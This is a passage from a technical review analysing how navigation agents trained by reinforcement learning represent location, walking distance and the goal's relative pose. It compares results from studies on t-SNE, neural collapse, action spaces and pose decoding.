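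In a more natural environment, with a forest, a river and a cave, the autoencoder's vector distances did relate to physical distances, but more weakly than the predicting network's. Vector distance carried 0.227 bits of information about physical distance in the autoencoder, compared with 0.627 bits in the predicting network. Similarity between pictures can therefore explain part of a positive result, but not necessarily all of it. Gornet and Thomson's correlations are not directly comparable with the 0.67, because they relate vector distance to the logarithm of physical distance.

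The frozen ResNet-50 features would again be the baseline for the target-driven agent. If matched pairs of these features also gave a correlation near 0.67, reward training would not have made distances between vectors follow distances in the room any more closely. Muryy and colleagues do not report the correlation for these features.

High correlations from other networks also need careful interpretation. *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.90 between vector distances and straight-line distances in a maze, and interprets it as clear evidence of an internal mental map. The vectors come from the first layer of a graph network, which has one vector for each cell of the maze, so a place's vector does not vary with camera orientation. This kind of layer also combines each cell's features with those of its neighbours, so adjacent cells will tend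 to get similar vectors even before training. Only a comparison with random weights could show how much of the 0.90 correlation is due to training.

### Straight-line distance and walking distance

Both groups compared the distances between vectors with straight-line distances in the room. But the agent has to walk around the furniture, and its reward depends on how many actions it takes, so training might lead the network to arrange its vectors by walking distance. The correlation with straight-line distance would then understate how well the vectors reflect distances in the room.

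In this task, distance in metres and distance in actions differ even in an empty room, because turns count as actions. The agent can reach the point 0.5 m ahead in one action. To reach the point 0.5 m to its left and face the same way as before, it needs three: a turn, a step and a turn back. Two opposite views from one spot are 0 m apart but two turns apart. Some of the variation between vectors that comes from camera orientation is therefore noise when distance is measured in metres, but could be meaningful when it is measured in actions. Variation that comes from the goal is noise under both measures, because changing the goal image does not move or turn the agent.

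Distances between vectors would be easy to compare with distances in the room. The code in *Target Driven Visual Navigation with Distributed PPO* loads scene files that already contain the coordinates of poses and the shortest-path distances between them. Zhu and colleagues also computed shortest paths, but used them only to judge the agent's performance.

A higher correlation with walking distance would still not prove that the vectors follow it, because places far apart in a straight line are usually far apart on foot too. *Integration of Euclidean and path distances in hippocampal maps* describes the same problem in research on the human brain. An earlier study found that hippocampal activity varied with both straight-line distance and estimated travel time, but the two were so highly correlated that their effects were hard to separate.

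*Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2026) works around this for simulated robots in a U-shaped maze. The agents use contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the critic learns one embedding for the current state and action and another for a goal. Training places the two embeddings close together if the agent is likely to reach the goal from that state and action. The paper compares ordinary critics with critics that measure the distance between embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space that is almost flat over short distances but resembles a branching tree over long ones.

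Klein and colleagues first ranked 20,000 pairs of states and goals by embedding distance and by route distance, and the two rankings agreed better for the hyperbolic critics. Since a critic that tracked only straight-line distance would also score well on this test, they then selected goals at similar straight-line distances whose routes differed in length by at least 10 units. They counted how often a critic assigned the larger distance to the goal with the longer route. Guessing gives 50%, and ranking by straight-line distance gives about the same. The hyperbolic critics chose correctly more often than the ordinary ones. They also computed the direction of movement that would increase the critic's value fastest. For goals on the other side of a wall, the direction computed from the ordinary critics tended to point at the wall.

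Similar work confirms that an agent's training strongly affects which distance its vectors follow. In *ChronoSRL* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot walks to a goal from every free cell of a maze. Its training includes extra terms that shape the distances between embeddings. In one maze, these distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps the robot still needed, but without the extra terms there was no clear positive relation. In another maze, where the goal lay behind a wall, the distances partly followed the straight line through the wall. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the goal's coordinates in the policy's input with the goal's direction and distance in the critic's embedding space. The resulting agent captured shortest-path distances more accurately than the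 standard one.

Walking distance depends on which moves are allowed. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) compares embedding distances in mazes with two sets of shortest paths. One set allows only moves up, down, left and right, while the other also allows diagonal moves, which usually makes the paths shorter. Zhu and colleagues' agent can only step and turn, so those actions determine its walking distances.

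These later agents learn distances between embeddings as part of their training, whereas Zhu and colleagues' agent only had to output good actions and an estimate of future reward. Their results do not show which distance its vectors follow, but Klein and colleagues' test would be easy to apply to it. A researcher would keep the goal and camera orientation fixed, pick pairs of locations that are the same straight-line distance apart but take different numbers of actions to travel between, and check which pairs have vectors that are farther apart. The nine test locations in the bathroom give only 36 pairs for each combination of goal and orientation, so a larger room with more furniture in the way would be a better place to start.

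## Why goal and camera orientation dominate

In the bathroom, distances between vectors matched distances in the room fairly well only among contexts that shared a goal and a camera orientation, so these two factors together must strongly affect where the vectors lie. Muryy and colleagues showed this effect in a t-SNE plot of the bathroom's fused vectors.

### Groups within groups

The points in the plot clump by goal image, except that the points for goals 4 and 5, whose images look very similar, mix in a single clump. Muryy and colleagues coloured the points in this clump by camera orientation, and the orientations separated clearly. They also coloured points by the camera's distance from a fixed reference point, and the colour changed gradually along strips of points with the same orientation.

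Location therefore affects the vectors, but the effect is visible only among contexts that share a goal and an orientation. Many places in a room are equally far from the reference point, so the gradient does not show that a strip preserves both coordinates.

How much the plot can show depends on how t-SNE works. For each vector, the method converts the distances to all other vectors into probabilities of being its neighbour:

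$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The method chooses the width σ for each vector so that all of them have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points around the plane until the neighbour probabilities calculated from their positions match the originals as closely as possible.

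Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) point out in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that increasing every squared distance by the same constant doesn't change the probabilities this formula gives, because the numerator and each term of the denominator shrink by the same factor. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between two vectors in the same group and 9 between two vectors in different groups, so that the vectors in different groups are three times as far apart. After adding 1,000 to both squared distances, the distances are almost equal, at 31.64 and 31.76, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot.

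The order of the neighbours is also the same in both cases, and earlier proofs show that t-SNE draws well-separated clusters as clusters. The plot is therefore reasonable evidence that a vector's nearest neighbours mostly share its goal, and that the nearest of these also share its orientation. It is poor evidence of how wide the gaps are. We also can't tell from the correlations whether goal matters more than orientation, because Muryy and colleagues held both fixed at once. A direct test would be to calculate how much of the vectors' variance comes from goal, orientation and location, but they do not report this.

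### What the inputs alone would produce

Muryy and colleagues remark that one might expect goal and orientation to dominate, given the inputs to the network. They do not develop the argument, but it can be worked out from the architecture. The fusion layer receives the observation embedding v and the goal's embedding g, each with 512 numbers. For two contexts, the squared distance between these combined inputs is

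$$D^2 = \lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2 + \lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert^2.$$

The second term is zero if the goals match and otherwise a fixed amount for that pair of goals, wherever the camera stands. Each goal image is also a view of the room and passes through the same siamese weights, so this amount should be about as large as the difference between two arbitrary views. The first term is often much smaller, because a step of 0.5 m changes the picture only moderately. A context's nearest neighbours will therefore usually have the same goal and a similar view. Since t-SNE mainly preserves near neighbours, it could produce a separate cluster for each goal even if the goal contributed no more to the overall spread than the view did.

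Orientation affects the view more than location does. A turn of 90 degrees replaces most of the picture, or all of it if the camera's field of view is 90 degrees or less. Some views in different directions will still look alike, such as two views of bare tiles, so the groups for different orientations can touch. But the gap between two goals is the same for every view, which may be why goal forms the outer grouping and orientation the inner one.

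If this explanation is right, the pattern could have arisen without reward training. A layer with random weights roughly preserves the relative distances among its inputs, so an untrained network should produce similar groups. The explanation also accounts for the mixing of goals 4 and 5, because similar goal images make the second term small.

### What the outputs require

Training could also have produced the pattern. The agent outputs four action probabilities and one value, and training changes the weights only to improve these outputs. The last layer has to represent two contexts differently only if they require different outputs.

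Suppose the agent stands at one spot in an open room. Goal image A shows the view from three steps to the north, facing north. Goal image B shows the view from three steps to the east, facing east. The camera faces either north or east, which gives four contexts:

| Camera faces | Goal | Best next action | Actions left | Value (ignoring the discount) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | Step forward | 3 | 9.97 |
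| East | A | Turn left | 4 | 9.96 |
| North | B | Turn right | 4 | 9.96 |
| East | B | Step forward | 3 | 9.97 |

The simplest kind of map would give these contexts the same vector, because they share a location. A network that did this could not choose the right action in each context, since it has to separate stepping forward, turning left and turning right. The two contexts where the right action is a forward step could share a vector, because their values are also equal, even though their goals and orientations differ. In the combined inputs, these two are as far apart as any pair in the table, because both terms of D² are above zero.

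The critic and the actor need to distinguish between states in different ways. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an ideal critic representation as one that separates states by their value, and shows that this may not contain enough information to choose an action. In the example, the contexts that call for a left turn and a right turn have the same value, so the agent could not choose between them from a vector that recorded only the value. The last scene-specific layer in Zhu and colleagues' network serves both outputs, so its vectors have to separate states both by value and by the action they call for.

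Different places can also have similar representations. If the agent moves one step north while facing north with goal A, the best action is still to step forward, so the actor could treat the two places as identical, and the value rises by only 0.01.

If training arranged the vectors entirely around the outputs, contexts with different goals would mix whenever they called for the same action and had similar values. In the plot, contexts with different goals mostly stay apart, which fits better with an arrangement based on the inputs. However, Muryy and colleagues did not colour the points by action, so the clumps may contain smaller groups organised by action. Training also doesn't have to remove the differences between goals, because the outputs depend on only a few of the last layer's 512 directions and differences along the others don't affect them.

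### Policies whose vectors group by action

Some trained policies group together vectors that call for the same action. Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, studied networks that learn from images to imitate an expert. One of their tasks was Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player either does nothing or fires one of three engines. They first trained an expert by reinforcement learning on the game's internal state and recorded 500 demonstrations. They then trained a second network, with a ResNet-18 image encoder, to predict the expert's action from four consecutive images.

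Qi and colleagues labelled each of the encoder's feature vectors with the expert's action. For each pair of actions a and b, they compared the spread within the two classes with the distance between their means:

$$\mathrm{CDNV}_{a,b} = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}{2\lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2}$$

This ratio, the class-distance normalised variance, is zero if all vectors in each class coincide. Its average over all pairs of actions fell during training and approached zero. The class means also moved towards equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between them. Researchers first observed this arrangement, known as neural collapse, in image classifiers. Because the classes became tighter during training, similarity between the pictures cannot be the whole explanation.

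The results were less simple for robots with continuous movements. Qi and colleagues trained policies to push a T-shaped block onto a target, using 500 demonstrations, and to stack blocks, using 1,000. When they sorted the expert's movements in the pushing task into five classes with k-means clustering, the ratio rose during training. The ratio fell in both tasks when they instead used eight classes based on the relative pose of the block and its target. The vectors therefore grouped by what the robot still had to achieve rather than by its exact movements.

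These policies learned by imitation, with the expert's action as the correct answer for every example, whereas Zhu and colleagues' agent received only rewards. Qi and colleagues also let training change the whole image encoder, but Zhu and colleagues froze theirs, so reward training could regroup the vectors only in the layers above it. In Qi and colleagues' pushing task, training the whole encoder gave a score of about 63%, compared with 30% for a frozen ResNet already trained on ImageNet.

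In *Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025), Zhou, Yang and colleagues looked for the same grouping in agents trained by reinforcement learning. In a small grid world, the last-layer vectors of states with the same best action converged towards a common mean. The same happened in a car-racing game, but not in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The grid world met three conditions: the agent explored every state, each action was best in the same number of states, and the agent visited all states equally often.

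The bathroom probably meets only the first of these. The agent had time to explore all 900 contexts, but its four actions are unlikely to be best equally often, and an agent that has learned good routes will visit some places much more than others. Its vectors may therefore group only partially by action.

Partial grouping also appears in networks trained by imitation to reach a goal image. In *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation*, Son, Kim and Seo (2026) examined NoMaD, a network trained on about 140 hours of recorded robot navigation, whose encoder combines the current view with the goal image. They divided the goal directions in front of the robot into five classes, from far left to far right, and projected the encoder's vectors for held-out data onto a single axis.

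The classes appeared in the right order but overlapped heavily. The order is weak evidence, because Son and colleagues chose the axis to fit it, but the overlap suggests that training on actions alone left the vectors only loosely arranged by goal direction, even though the robot had to steer by it. When the team trained the encoder beforehand to arrange its vectors by goal direction, the peaks of the "far" and "near" classes on each side were six to nine times as far apart as in the ordinary network. The success rate on a simulated city route with several intersections rose from 48% to 74%.

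### Changing the actions while keeping the pictures

A stronger test of the training objective is to change the outputs a network must produce without changing its inputs. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, did this with simulated agents in a square arena. In their guidance task, the agent had to find an unmarked goal at a fixed location, using the coloured walls as landmarks.

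Some agents had allocentric actions, defined relative to the room. Whichever way they faced, they could move in any of six compass directions or turn to face one. Others had egocentric actions, defined relative to their own orientation, and could step forward or turn 60 degrees left or right. Both kinds saw similar images and learned through a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward for each possible action.

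Vijayabaskaran and Cheng then examined the 50 units in the layer before the outputs. They counted a unit as place-like if it was active in less than half of the arena and its active region stayed in the same place whichever way the agent faced. Place-like units developed in the agents with allocentric actions but not in those with egocentric actions. Both kinds of agent learned at a similar speed, and the allocentric agents performed only slightly better at the end.

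This is what we would expect from the argument about outputs. The best allocentric action from a given place is the same for all six orientations, so the network can merge them. When actions are egocentric, the best one changes as the agent turns, so the network has to keep the orientations separate. The difference in pictures is a less likely explanation, because the agents had a 240-degree field of view and a 60-degree turn left three quarters of the scene in view.

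The place-like units may be a by-product of producing the agent's outputs. The agent lost one point per step, so accurate estimates of future reward had to reflect its distance from the goal. With a single fixed goal, the distance and direction to the goal determine the agent's location. An agent with several goals would need different estimates at the same place depending on the goal, as Zhu and colleagues' agent does.

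The task also mattered. In the aiming task, the agent had to reach a visible red cylinder that moved every ten trials. Agents with egocentric actions mostly developed units that were active when the cylinder was at a particular distance and direction from the agent. Agents with allocentric actions developed far fewer of these units and few place-like units. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng conclude that the coding depends on the task and action space together. The comparison between tasks is less clean than the comparison between action spaces, because the cylinder also changes the images the agent sees.

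Vijayabaskaran and Cheng also trained agents on 80% of the possible starting points in the guidance task and tested them on the rest. Agents with egocentric actions did worse from new starting points, and the gap widened in larger arenas. They suggest that these agents essentially memorised sequences of actions for particular views. Zhu and colleagues' agent also steps and turns relative to its own orientation, so its training does little to make it represent the four views from one spot as the same place. The comparison is limited because a count of place-like units doesn't directly measure distances between whole vectors. A decoder could still recover location from many units that are not individually place-like.

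### Removing an input

A network can also depend heavily on a small input. In *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2026), the agent again looked for a fixed, unmarked goal. This time it received both camera images and a goal vector of three numbers: the distance to the goal, the direction to the goal and the agent's own heading. Each image had 48 by 12 pixels in three colours, or 1,728 numbers.

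After training, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng removed either the images or the three-number goal vector and counted the place-like units again. The number fell in both cases, but it fell further without the goal vector. When they supplied only the goal vector and rotated its direction, the places where the units were active rotated around the goal by almost the same angle. Many of these places moved much less when the images were also present.

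The training schedule also affected whether place-like units stayed active in the same place after an input was removed. Some agents always had both the goal vector and the images during training, while others regularly lost one of them for ten trials at a time. In the agents that always had both, almost all the remaining place-like units became active in a different place once an input was removed. In the agents trained with interruptions, many units kept their place with only the goal vector, and fewer did with only the images.

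The goal's half share of the fusion layer's input therefore does not determine how strongly it affects the fused vectors. The weights can amplify a small input or suppress a large one, depending on what is useful in training. However, unlike a goal image, the goal vector in this experiment gives the agent's location, because the goal is fixed and the vector contains its distance and direction. It is unsurprising, then, that place-like units depended on it.

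The experiment also shows that an input's effect on the vectors is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Agents that had always received both inputs reached the goal in about 56% of test trials with images alone and 39% with the goal vector alone. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction to the effect on place-like units.

### The comparison with brains

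Muryy and colleagues think the dependence on the goal resembles biology. They note that many studies also find that the task affects how people and animals represent shape and space. In some experiments, for example, people's perception of depth from binocular vision depended on what they had to do. They also compare decoding location from the agent's vectors with decoding it from grid cells, neurons that are each active at many regularly spaced places. A single grid cell does not identify one location, so the brain would need a fairly elaborate way to extract location from grid cells alone.

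The resemblance is suggestive but does not show a common cause. Zhu and colleagues gave the network a goal image at every step, so some dependence on the goal was built in. In a brain, the current goal has to come from memory or other areas, and its influence on spatial coding could have quite different origins.

### Separating the causes in this agent

Both the inputs and the training objective could produce separation by goal and orientation. The existing plot cannot show how much each contributed, but further measurements on the same network could. The ratio that Qi and colleagues used is convenient for this because researchers can calculate it for any set of labels, such as goal, orientation or best action.

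Since the observation embedding does not depend on the goal, grouping by goal must begin where the network combines it with the goal embedding. A researcher could calculate the ratio for the combined embeddings, the fusion layer's output and the last scene-specific layer. If the inputs explain the pattern, the goals should already be well separated in the combined embeddings, and later layers should add little separation. If the objective matters, grouping by action should become tighter towards the outputs, and grouping by goal may become looser.

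Repeating the calculation on an untrained network, with the ResNet-50 features kept and random weights in every later layer, would show what the architecture produces by itself. If the t-SNE plot still grouped points by goal and separated orientations within each group, reward training would not be necessary to explain the pattern. Training could still have made the groups tighter or looser, and comparing the ratios would show whether it had.

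A more direct test compares pairs of contexts with the same view but different goals. The bathroom has 180 views, so there are 180 such pairs for any two goals. In the combined embeddings, the distance between the two contexts is the same for all 180 pairs. Later layers are nonlinear, so the distances there can vary, but nothing obvious in the inputs would make them smaller when both goals require the same action. If they are smaller in the trained network but not in the untrained one, the training objective must have contributed.

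The fusion layer would be the best place to run this test. The action scores are linear functions of the last layer's vector, so two contexts with different action probabilities must have different vectors at that layer. Some relation between distance and action is therefore unavoidable there.

The vectors for goals 4 and 5 mix, but this does not show whether the cause is similar images or similar actions, because two similar goal images may come from nearby poses and call for the same actions almost everywhere. To test this, a researcher could train the agent on two goal images that look alike but come from opposite ends of a room. If their vectors still mixed in contexts where the agent had learned to act differently, image similarity would be the better explanation. If the vectors separated, training must have caused the separation.

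## Does the agent encode where the goal is relative to itself?

Zhu and colleagues' agent needs to know the direction and distance of the goal more than its own coordinates in the room when choosing its actions. If the fused vectors described where the goal is relative to the agent, they would vary strongly with both the goal and the camera's orientation, and Muryy and colleagues found that they do.

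### Relative pose in a plane

The relative pose is the shift and rotation that would take the current camera to the camera that took the goal image. Suppose the agent stands at (x, y) and faces in direction θ, measured anticlockwise from east, and the goal camera stood at (x_g, y_g) and faced in direction θ_g. Then

$$a = (x_g - x)\cos\theta + (y_g - y)\sin\theta$$

$$l = -(x_g - x)\sin\theta + (y_g - y)\cos\theta$$

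$$\varphi = \theta_g - \theta$$

The goal is *a* metres ahead and *l* metres to the left, and the camera must end up turned left by *φ*. A negative *l* means the goal is to the right.

| Agent | Goal camera | Ahead (a) | Left (l) | Turn (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At (1, 1), facing north | At (3, 4), facing west | 3 m | −2 m | 90° |
| At (1, 2), facing north | At (3, 4), facing west | 2 m | −2 m | 90° |
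| At (1, 1), facing east | At (3, 4), facing west | 2 m | 3 m | 180° |
| At (6, 5), facing east | At (9, 3), facing north | 3 m | −2 m | 90° |

A feature vector containing only a and l would change by exactly 1 when the agent steps 1 m north, but by 5.1 when it turns from north to east on the spot. The agents at (1, 1) and (6, 5) are 6.4 m apart, but they have the same vector because their goals are in the same position relative to them. The vector is therefore a poor guide to room coordinates, even though it contains the exact direction and distance of the goal.

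For contexts that share a goal and an orientation, distances between such vectors would equal distances in the room, so the correlation would be 1. Across all pairs of contexts, it would be much lower. The bathroom correlations have the same pattern. If the vector also identified the goal, a decoder could still recover the agent's location by working backwards from the goal's pose.

The bathroom results are compatible with a code for relative pose, but the network's inputs and required actions could also explain them. Muryy and colleagues saved data that would allow a direct test, because each context's relative pose can be calculated from the coordinates and angles of the two cameras. A decoder trained to predict relative pose would have to be tested on a goal left out of its training, because otherwise it could learn where each of the five goals is.

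### Comparing a view with a goal image

In an unfamiliar building, an agent that can see part of the goal scene has to work out the relative pose from two pictures. Turning the camera between them would shift every object by the same angle, but also moving it would shift near objects more than distant ones. To separate the turn from the movement, the network has to match the parts of the two pictures that show the same objects. Even perfect matches don't determine how far the camera moved, because a room twice as large and a movement twice as long would produce the same pictures. The network has to estimate that distance from other cues, such as the usual size of a door.

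A network that uses late fusion, such as Zhu and colleagues' siamese network, encodes the current view and the goal image separately and compares only the resulting vectors. The view's vector therefore has to preserve the positions of any details a goal image might show.

Channel stacking combines the two colour pictures, which have three channels each, into one picture with six. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across its input, can then compare the two pictures from the first layer onward. However, each filter covers the same small area in both pictures, and an object that appears in both is usually in a different place in each. Space-to-depth widens this area by moving each 4 by 4 block of positions into the channels.

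Cross-attention can link any two parts directly. The network divides both pictures into patches and computes a query vector q for each patch of one picture and a key vector k for each patch of the other. The weight that links patch i to patch j is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where d is the length of the vectors. Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End (Instance)-Image Goal Navigation through Correspondence as an Emergent Phenomenon*, plotted these weights for a trained network and found that they linked patches showing the same part of the scene. The training had never included correct matches.

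Comparing the two pictures early in the network greatly increases the agent's success rate. In *FGPrompt*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained agents for 50 million steps in Gibson scenes. The success rate was 13.0% with separate encoders and 14.6% when the two encoders shared their weights. It was 54.8% when the pictures were placed side by side in one input, and 78.9% when their channels were stacked.

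Sun and colleagues tested another design, in which the goal image's features adjusted how the network processed the current view. Success was 77.3% when these features kept their positions in the image, but 32.0% when they were averaged over the whole image. This comparison is useful because the two versions differed mainly in spatial detail. *ViNT* (2023), which describes a general navigation network for robots, also reports that late fusion performed poorly, and attributes this to the importance of features that relate the view to the goal.

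### Decoding relative pose from trained agents

With longer training, Sun and colleagues' stacking agents reached success rates of 90% to 92% on Gibson without pose labels, so reward alone might teach a network to estimate relative pose. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf tested this in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* by training agents with different encoders under identical conditions.

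Each agent trained in the Habitat simulator for 500 million steps across 72 Gibson scenes and was then tested in 14 others. The agents could move forward 0.25 m, turn 10 degrees or stop. They received a reward for success and another at each step for reducing the walking distance to the goal. The reward therefore carried information about the goal's distance but did not explicitly include its direction.

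Monaci and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained decoders with about 3 million parameters on them. Each decoder predicted the translation t and rotation R from the current camera to the goal camera. It also predicted the visibility v, which is the share of the goal image's patches that the current view shows. The loss over image pairs was

$$L = \sum_i \Big[\, |v_i - v_i^*| + \mathbf{1}_{v_i^* > \tau}\big(|t_i - t_i^*| + |R_i - R_i^*|\big) \Big],$$

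where asterisks mark the true values. The indicator term switches off the pose part when visibility is at or below a threshold τ, because the pictures then share too little for a comparison. Monaci and colleagues generated about 68 million image pairs from three collections of scenes, and kept the training and validation scenes separate. The decoders therefore could not succeed by memorising rooms.

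They ran the navigation experiments with two simulator settings. By default, an agent that hits a wall in Habitat slides along it. With sliding off, it stops, as a real robot would, and often gets stuck. Sun and colleagues had left sliding on.

The table shows the success rates and the share of decoded poses within 2 m and 20 degrees of the true pose. ResNet9 is a small convolutional network, and ViT-Small is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them using attention.

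| Encoder | Success, sliding allowed | Success, sliding forbidden | Poses decoded, sliding allowed | Poses decoded, sliding forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, ResNet9 | 13.8% | 12.8% | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Late fusion, ResNet9 with space-to-depth | 12.5% | 13.2% | 29.6% | 28.5% |
| Late fusion, ViT-Small | 12.5% | 6.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Stacking, ResNet9 | 83.2% | 44.6% | 29.3% | 26.9% |
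| Stacking, ResNet9 with space-to-depth | 83.6% | 31.7% | 41.6% | 31.9% |
| Stacking, ViT-Small | 71.1% | 35.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cross-attention, reward only | 0% | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cross-attention, trained on pose beforehand | 90.5% | 81.7% | 96.8% | 96.8% (same frozen encoder) |

Bono and colleagues trained the last encoder to predict relative pose and visibility before any navigation. Without this pretraining, the same large network learned nothing useful from reward. Stacking did well when sliding was allowed, but its success rate fell by roughly half or more when Monaci and colleagues disabled sliding. They conclude that reward alone is not enough for this task in realistic conditions, and that navigation success correlates with how well relative pose can be decoded.

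Zhu and colleagues' agent may still encode relative pose, even though late fusion failed here. It trained in the same rooms where it navigated, so its weights could store where a known goal lies relative to each known view, even when the pictures of the two have nothing in common. The Gibson agents had to compare pictures from buildings they had never visited.

### From correlation to mechanism

The correlation could mean that the agents navigate by estimating relative pose, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between pose accuracy and success is about 0.6 across the eight reward-trained encoders with decoding scores in the table, counting each sliding setting separately. It falls to about 0.2 without the best encoder (stacking with space-to-depth, sliding allowed). With a stricter threshold of 1 m and 10 degrees, the correlation is about 0.8 with that encoder and 0.7 without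 it. A positive relation is plausible, but eight encoders from four designs are too few to establish how strong it is. Adding the pose-trained encoder would strengthen the correlation, but its pose accuracy results directly from its training and is little evidence of what navigation training produces.

Some encoders with nearly equal pose accuracy had very different success rates. With sliding allowed, decoders recovered 29.6% of poses from late fusion with space-to-depth and 29.3% from plain stacking, but the first had a success rate of 12.5% and the second 83.2%. This may be because the decoders received the encoder's last spatial feature maps, in which features still have positions, while the policy receives them only after a further layer has compressed them, to 128 numbers per picture with late fusion. A decoder with 3 million parameters could compare the two maps itself and recover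 a pose that the compressed vectors no longer contain.

Low decoding scores also need to be compared with a baseline. With the encoder from an agent that never reached a goal, the decoder still placed 22.9% of poses within 2 m and 20 degrees, only slightly below the 26% to 30% for late fusion. DINOv2, a large image network trained without pose labels or navigation, scored 34.0% with late fusion, higher than seven of the eight reward-trained encoders. Because DINOv2 is much larger than those encoders, this is not a fair comparison of training methods, but it shows that a score of this size does not require navigation training.

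Stronger evidence comes from moving weights between agents. Monaci and colleagues took the stacking agent with space-to-depth that they had trained with sliding and used its weights where sliding was forbidden:

| Weights taken from the agent trained with sliding | Further training without sliding | Success without sliding | Poses decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything, from scratch | 31.7% | 31.9% |
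| Whole agent | None | 54.6% | 41.6% |
| Whole agent | Everything | 65.7% | 41.4% |
| Encoder only | Memory and policy, from scratch | 26.4% | 41.6% |
| Encoder only | Encoder, plus memory and policy from scratch | 38.5% | 41.6% |
| Memory and policy only | Encoder, from scratch | 0% | 22.9% |
| Memory and policy only | Everything, with the encoder from scratch | 6.1% | 26.1% |

The whole agent, when transferred to the condition without sliding, did better than an agent trained in that condition from the start. Transferring only the encoder raised success from 31.7% to 38.5% when it was trained further, but didn't help when it stayed frozen. The encoder therefore accounts for part of the advantage. Transferring the whole agent gave 65.7% success with almost the same pose accuracy, so the memory and policy must account for much of the difference.

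Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps getting stuck rarely sees the goal, so its encoder gets little training in comparing views with goal images. If so, better navigation also improves pose accuracy, because agents that move well collect better training examples. This alone could cause the two to correlate, even if the policy made little use of the decoded pose.

Bono and colleagues changed the encoder's preparation directly. In cross-view completion, the network fills in hidden patches of one picture using another picture of the same scene, which encourages it to match parts of the two but requires no pose labels. They then froze the encoder and trained the rest of the agent for 100 million steps. For the two largest versions of the network, they found:

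| Preparation of the encoder | Poses within 2 m and 20° | Navigation success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 7–7% |
| Cross-view completion only | Not reported | 60–66% |
| Pose and visibility only | 66–67% | 12–24% |
| Both | 97–99% | 81–82% |

Training on pose alone gave fairly accurate poses but poor navigation, while cross-view completion gave good navigation without any pose labels. The ability to match parts of the pictures therefore seems more important than pose labels, although adding pose training to cross-view completion improved navigation further. Bono and colleagues did not decode pose from the encoder trained only with cross-view completion, so agents using it may still have extracted relative pose from the matches.

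Improvements in already accurate pose estimates brought diminishing returns in navigation success. After both kinds of preparation and 200 million steps of navigation training, the largest network estimated 97.5% of poses to within 1 m and 10 degrees and had a navigation success rate of 82.0%. The smallest network estimated 80.3% of poses that accurately and had a success rate of 79.3%. Pose training did not help a late-fusion network, which succeeded in 8.0% of episodes, compared with 10.1% for a similar network without pose training.

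As with location, only an intervention could show that an agent uses relative pose. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on simulated maze robots that receive numbers instead of pictures. They described each goal by its exact route distances from up to 256 landmarks, then corrupted those distances. In one large maze, the strongest corruption of the long distances partly reversed the order of distant goals, but the success rate fell by only 5 to 6 percentage points.

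The corruption was fixed during training, so each goal presumably kept a distinctive vector that the policy could learn to use as a label. By contrast, adding simple functions of the robot's own coordinates to its input raised success from 32% to 84% with one of the learning methods. These robots learned from recorded movements, and the result may not apply to image goals. But it does show that a policy may not need accurate goal distances even when its input contains them.

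### Training on pose directly

Some systems from 2026 make pose an explicit part of the training. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026) trained a small drone to fly to the viewpoint of a photograph. The drone's visual network uses cross-attention between the current view and the goal image. Before learning to control flight, it learned to predict 12 numbers describing the goal's relative position and rotation and the drone's own velocity and rate of turning. The drone then imitated a teacher that had access to the true values, and later improved through reinforcement learning.

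The drone reached 82.3% of goals on 1,000 flights through 100 unfamiliar simulated buildings. To succeed, it had to be within 0.15 m and 10 degrees of the goal and moving slower than 0.08 m/s, a much stricter standard than stopping within 1 m. In 25 flights with a real drone, the success rate was 84%.

When Nascivera and colleagues skipped the visual training stage, the drone never got past the easiest of 20 difficulty levels during imitation. The skipped stage also trained the network to reproduce the teacher's internal vectors, so the experiment does not show how much the pose labels contributed on their own.

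*PoseVLN* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these effects in a robot that follows written directions. Its network predicts how the robot's own pose will change over the next four actions, not its pose relative to the goal. Training the network to make this prediction, without feeding the result back as an input, raised success only from 57.0% to 57.5%. When the network also received its predicted poses as inputs, success rose to 64.6%. Removing these inputs from the fully trained network lowered success to 62.9%, so most of the improvement did not depend on them at test time.

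The agent nevertheless failed more often in episodes with larger position errors. Its success rate was 71.2% in the fifth of episodes with the smallest errors and 45.0% in the fifth with the largest. Difficult episodes may have caused both the errors and the failures, since success was also much lower on tasks that involved many collisions.

Other systems supply relative pose more directly. Deng and colleagues use a geometry model to calculate the goal camera's pose and accept the result only if the matches between images are reliable enough. The robot then navigates to that pose and refines the estimate as the matches improve.

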